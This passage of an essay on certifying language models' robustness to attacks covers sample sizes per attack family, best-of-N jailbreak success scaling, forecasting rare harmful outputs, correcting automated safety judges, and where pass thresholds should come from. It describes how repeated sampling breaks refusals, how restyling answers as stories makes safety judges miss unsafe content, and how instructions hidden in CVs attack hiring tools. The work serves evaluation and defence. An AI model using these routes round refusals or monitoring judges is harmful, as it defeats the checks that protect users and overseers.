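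A deeper problem with the calculation for attack families is that nobody has a complete list of them. Assessors draw from the families they know or can build. Attackers start from the model as it is, try whatever might work and keep what does, so the new attacks that become public are far from a random sample. Even if the model resisted 95% of 200 families, an attacker could still use the other ten.

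Testing fifty-nine attack families would show how a model copes with the kinds of attack assessors can think of. Adaptive testers instead look for an attack the model can't cope with. No formula combines the two results into one percentage, so a certificate should report them separately.

### A limit that every family must meet

Face recognition laboratories report the result for the worst attack type, which suggests a rule that the error rate for every tested attack family must be below some limit. If the limit is 5%, 59 tests per family with no errors are enough for 95% confidence, however many families the assessor tests.

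Testing 20 families doesn't require the correction statisticians normally make when several tests give several chances of a wrong conclusion. The model passes only if it passes on all 20, so each extra family makes passing harder. If one family breaks the model at least 5% of the time, the chance of 59 clean results on that family is at most 4.9%, and good results on the other 19 can't raise it.

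A correction is necessary when a maker publishes a separate figure for each family, because readers or the maker can then pick out the best ones. If attacks in all 20 families had a true success rate of exactly 5%, there would be a 63% chance that at least one family would show no successful attacks in its 59 tests. The maker could then falsely advertise "below 5%, with 95% confidence" for that family. The simplest correction divides the 5% allowance for error among the 20 families, leaving 0.25% each. Each family then needs 117 tests without a successful attack, instead of 59.

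The 59-test rule is harsh on good models. A model that fails 1% of the time on each of ten families is well within the limit, but it has only a 0.3% chance of getting through 590 tests without a failure. The remedy is a larger sample with a few failures allowed:

| Highest acceptable rate | Tests per family, no failures allowed | Tests per family, up to five failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 208 |
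| 1% | 299 | about 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 10,500 |

With 208 tests per family and up to five failures allowed in each, the same model would pass all ten families 83% of the time. The risk of passing a bad model is still no more than 5%. Extra prompts cost little to run, so a standard should prefer the larger sample. The standard also has to fix the number of tests in advance, or a maker could keep testing until the results happened to look good.

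### A hundred tries

If each try has an independent chance r of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

With a 1% chance per try, an attacker who makes 100 tries succeeds 63% of the time.

The tries are rarely independent, though. Suppose three invented models all fail on 1% of first tries. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each try at any request, so after 100 tries per request it has failed on 63% of requests. The second has a 10% chance of failing on each try at a tenth of requests and never fails on the rest, so after 100 tries it has failed on about 10% of requests. The third always fails on one request in 100 and never on the others, so its share stays at 1% however many times the attacker tries. A test with one try per request can't distinguish these models.

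Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, try to predict the result of many tries from fewer. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For large numbers of tries, the share of requests that remain unbroken then shrinks by a fixed factor each time the number of tries is multiplied by ten:

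unbroken after N tries = unbroken after n tries × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from the test data. If 100 tries break 40% of requests and α is 0.3, 1,000 tries will cut the unbroken share from 60% to 30%. In the experiments, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were typically off by one or two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. The researchers also found an attack that did worse than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single tries can be wrong.

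The formula implies that every request eventually succeeds if the attacker keeps trying. That may be true when the model itself refuses, but it is false when a fixed filter always blocks the request. The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. A skilled attacker changes approach after each refusal and may do much better than the formula predicts.

An assessor can avoid these assumptions by treating a complete attack as one test. If the claim allows 100 tries, each test consists of 100 tries, and 299 tests (29,900 tries) without a success support a limit of 1% on each attacker's chance of success. Testing single tries instead would take about as many tries, because the success rate per try would have to be below about 0.01%, and the result would hold only if the tries were independent.

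### From thousands of tests to billions of requests

A popular chatbot answers far more requests in a day than any assessor can send. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply when it should refuse. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that a test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion requests would contain about a hundred.

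One way to estimate such risks is to measure how likely a model that refused a request is to comply if asked again. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave each test prompt a score of −log(−log p), where p is the probability of a bad answer. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate the score of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

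Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The experiments tested forecasts for sets up to 1,000 times larger than the sample. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measure the probability of any harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the model would need. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect its answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it. This method requires access to the model's parameters, which a notified body gets under the AI Act only as a last resort.

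The same researchers sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them, but when the model answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. False alarms may have inflated the 74% figure, since a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. For another model, Olmo-3-7B, the share was only 17.9%, so false alarms were evidently not that common for every model.

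Rewording that wasn't designed to get past refusals changed the estimated probabilities by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues still predicted the worst cases among unseen prompts, but they split a pool of paraphrases at random, so most of the unseen prompts were presumably new wordings of requests already in the sample.

All of these forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that real adversaries may adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum showed that the forecast can be far too low if real use includes a rare and risky kind of input that the test lacks, because the line then describes only the other inputs. In their experiment on real user prompts marked as toxic, they defined risk as the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word, and the method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models.

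The proposed solution is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error on new inputs by a factor of 14 to 60. But a maker that did this would be training its model to suit the assessor's method, so the assessor would have to check the forecast on kinds of input that the maker didn't have.

For certification, then, extrapolation is useful mainly for estimating how often ordinary users will run into a known kind of failure.

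### Correcting for the judge

The calculations so far take the judge's verdicts as correct. An automated judge has two error rates, usually expressed as its sensitivity (the share of unsafe answers it flags) and its specificity (the share of safe answers it passes). If θ is the true share of unsafe answers, the judge will flag

flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first part is correct flags and the second is false alarms. Solving for θ gives

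θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges.

The share of answers a judge flags can be higher or lower than the true rate, depending on the judge's sensitivity. Suppose a judge with 98% specificity flags 6% of a model's answers. The true rate is 5.1% (0.04/0.78) if the judge's sensitivity is 80%, but 8.3% (0.04/0.48) if it is 50%.

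At low failure rates, specificity matters even more, because nearly all the answers are safe and the judge could wrongly flag any of them. Suppose the assessor estimated the 98% specificity from 200 answers that people had labelled safe, four of which the judge wrongly flagged. The true false alarm rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. With 80% sensitivity, the corrected failure rate ranges from 6.9% down to 1.3%. Because that range includes values on both sides of 5%, an assessor enforcing a 5% limit needs far more than 200 human labels.

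The correction fails if the judge is bad enough. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the judge does better than random guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying it indiscriminately, because the variance grows as the formula's denominator shrinks, in proportion to its inverse square. In the example, lowering the judge's sensitivity from 80% to 50% makes the variance about 2.6 times as large.

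Results are most misleading when a weak judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that carry out transactions, describes a batch in which the judge reported no failures, so the formula had nothing to correct. An assessor who knows the judge's sensitivity can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. With 1,200 answers and no flags, the flagged share is below 0.25%. If the judge catches only a fifth of unsafe answers, the true rate could be five times as high, or 1.25%.

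### Judges and restyled answers

The assessor also has to measure the judge's error rates on the kind of answers it will mark. According to *When Scanners Lie* (2026), uncertainty about a judge's verdicts depends mainly on the type of attack and much less on the model under attack. That suggests the assessor needs a separate set of human labels for each type of attack.

Style alone can cause an automated judge to mislabel an answer. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers as bullet points, as news reports and as stories. People gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels as the originals. Bullet points made little difference to the automated judges, but three of the four missed more unsafe answers when they read like stories. HarmBench's judge was the worst affected, missing 36% of the unsafe answers instead of 12%. Only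 50 of the answers were unsafe, so the increase was 12 answers.

False alarms aside, an assessor who tested that judge on ordinary prose and then used it on stories would underestimate the failure rate by about a quarter. This is a particular risk in tests that restyle requests, because a model may answer in the same style.

Newer judges seem to do better. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added text before or after 600 answers without changing the answers, and compared the verdicts of eight judges. When the additions changed only the tone, two judges reversed about 2% of their correct verdicts, and the other language-model judges reversed at most 0.6%. Additions that also made a new claim had about three times as much effect on the two weaker judges. For one of these two, a stricter grading prompt that told it to ignore tone removed most of the problem. Asking a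 judge for three verdicts and taking the majority hardly helped, because the judge tended to repeat the same mistake.

Another approach is to test only with requests that judges mark reliably. *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept the 41 easiest requests out of 100, which raised the judges' average accuracy on its hard cases to 70%. That is still poor, and a certificate based on those requests wouldn't cover the others. For a result close to the limit, there is no good substitute for having people read the answers.

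### The draft standard on statistical methods

ISO (2025) has drafted an international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. ISO lists the draft as under development, with voting closed, and Serbia's standards institute dates that stage to 28 April 2026. The draft isn't a harmonised standard, so complying with it gives no presumption of conformity.

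Much of the draft is sensible. It requires the organisation to describe the conditions the system is meant for and the changes it should withstand, then test those changes separately and in meaningful combinations. The organisation must set a threshold beforehand and justify it. The draft also recommends using "minimal pairs", two inputs that differ only in the respect under test, such as a plain request and a reworded version of it. After release, the organisation must repeat the assessment regularly, and more often if the risks are higher.

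The draft's weak point is its decision rule, which counts a system as robust if the measured failure rate is below the threshold and requires no minimum sample size or confidence bound. A maker with a 5% threshold could run 20 tests, see no failures and declare the system robust, although that result is compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%. Adding one sentence that requires the upper confidence bound, rather than the measured rate, to be below the threshold would fix this.

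The draft also covers attackers only briefly. Its clause on measuring adversarial robustness is one short paragraph about changes up to a fixed maximum size. This excludes most rewording, as does the definition in the draft European cybersecurity standard.

### Why a proof doesn't settle the matter for language

No number of tests can exclude a rare failure, so a mathematical proof is an attractive alternative. Part 2 of the series (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which can produce a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. For an image classifier, a proof might establish that no change of up to 2% in the brightness of any pixel alters the answer for a given picture. The proof covers every such change, including those nobody would think to test.

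A similar proof for language requires a definition of the permitted changes. Replacing words with listed synonyms can be defined, although a 20-word sentence with five choices for each word already has about 95 trillion versions. "The same request in any style" has no mathematical definition, and neither does "a harmful answer". A correct proof about synonyms would therefore not cover the same request rewritten as a poem.

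Proofs are more promising for the simple parts around a model. The program that blocks high insulin doses compares two numbers, and an engineer could prove that it never lets through a number above the doctor's maximum. The proof wouldn't cover a dose that the model writes in a form the program can't read. The company could prevent this by letting only the program write doses, in a fixed format, and removing every other quantity from the model's answer, but recognising every quantity would be hard.

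### Where a pass mark could come from

None of these calculations explains why the limit should be 5% rather than 1% or 0.01%. That depends on how much harm a success does and how often people will try. A rough formula is

limit = tolerable harms per year / (attackers per year × chance that a success causes harm)

Suppose 200 people a year try to get a dangerous dose out of the app, and one success in 20 leads to a serious injury. If at most one injury in ten years is tolerable, the highest acceptable success rate is 0.1/(200 × 0.05), or 1% per attacker. The company's self-chosen limit of 2% would allow an injury every five years.

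A hiring tool could have a looser limit. If 1,000 applicants a year hide instructions in their CVs, each success takes an interview from another applicant, and no one will tolerate more than 50 lost interviews a year, the limit is 5%. If a successful attack could help someone kill thousands of people, the limit might need to be one in a million. An assessor would need three million tests with no successful attacks to support that limit, and the result would still cover only the attacks in the sample. A measured refusal rate can't be enough for such harms, so the maker needs other protection, such as removing the dangerous knowledge from the model or restricting who can use it.

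The inputs to the formula are guesses. If someone posts a working attack online, 200 attackers may become 2,000, and the limit for the dosing app would then fall from 1% to 0.1%. A maker that picks 5% because it is a round number is also guessing, but doesn't show how. Writing the guesses down lets other people dispute them and lets an authority revise the limit when real figures become available.

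The draft ISO standard lets the organisation that carries out the assessment set the threshold. Under internal control, that organisation is the maker, which saves money if the threshold is loose. A standards committee would be somewhat better, but companies sit on it too, and how many injuries are tolerable isn't an engineering question. Legislators set the emission limits for cars, and they or a public authority should set this threshold too, after hearing from patients, job applicants and others who would bear the harm.

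They need only a short table with a tolerable frequency for each of minor, serious and fatal harm, rather than a limit for every product. The Commission could put this table into common specifications. Standards committees could then work out the sample sizes, and assessors could change the attacks as often as necessary without having to decide again how much harm is acceptable.
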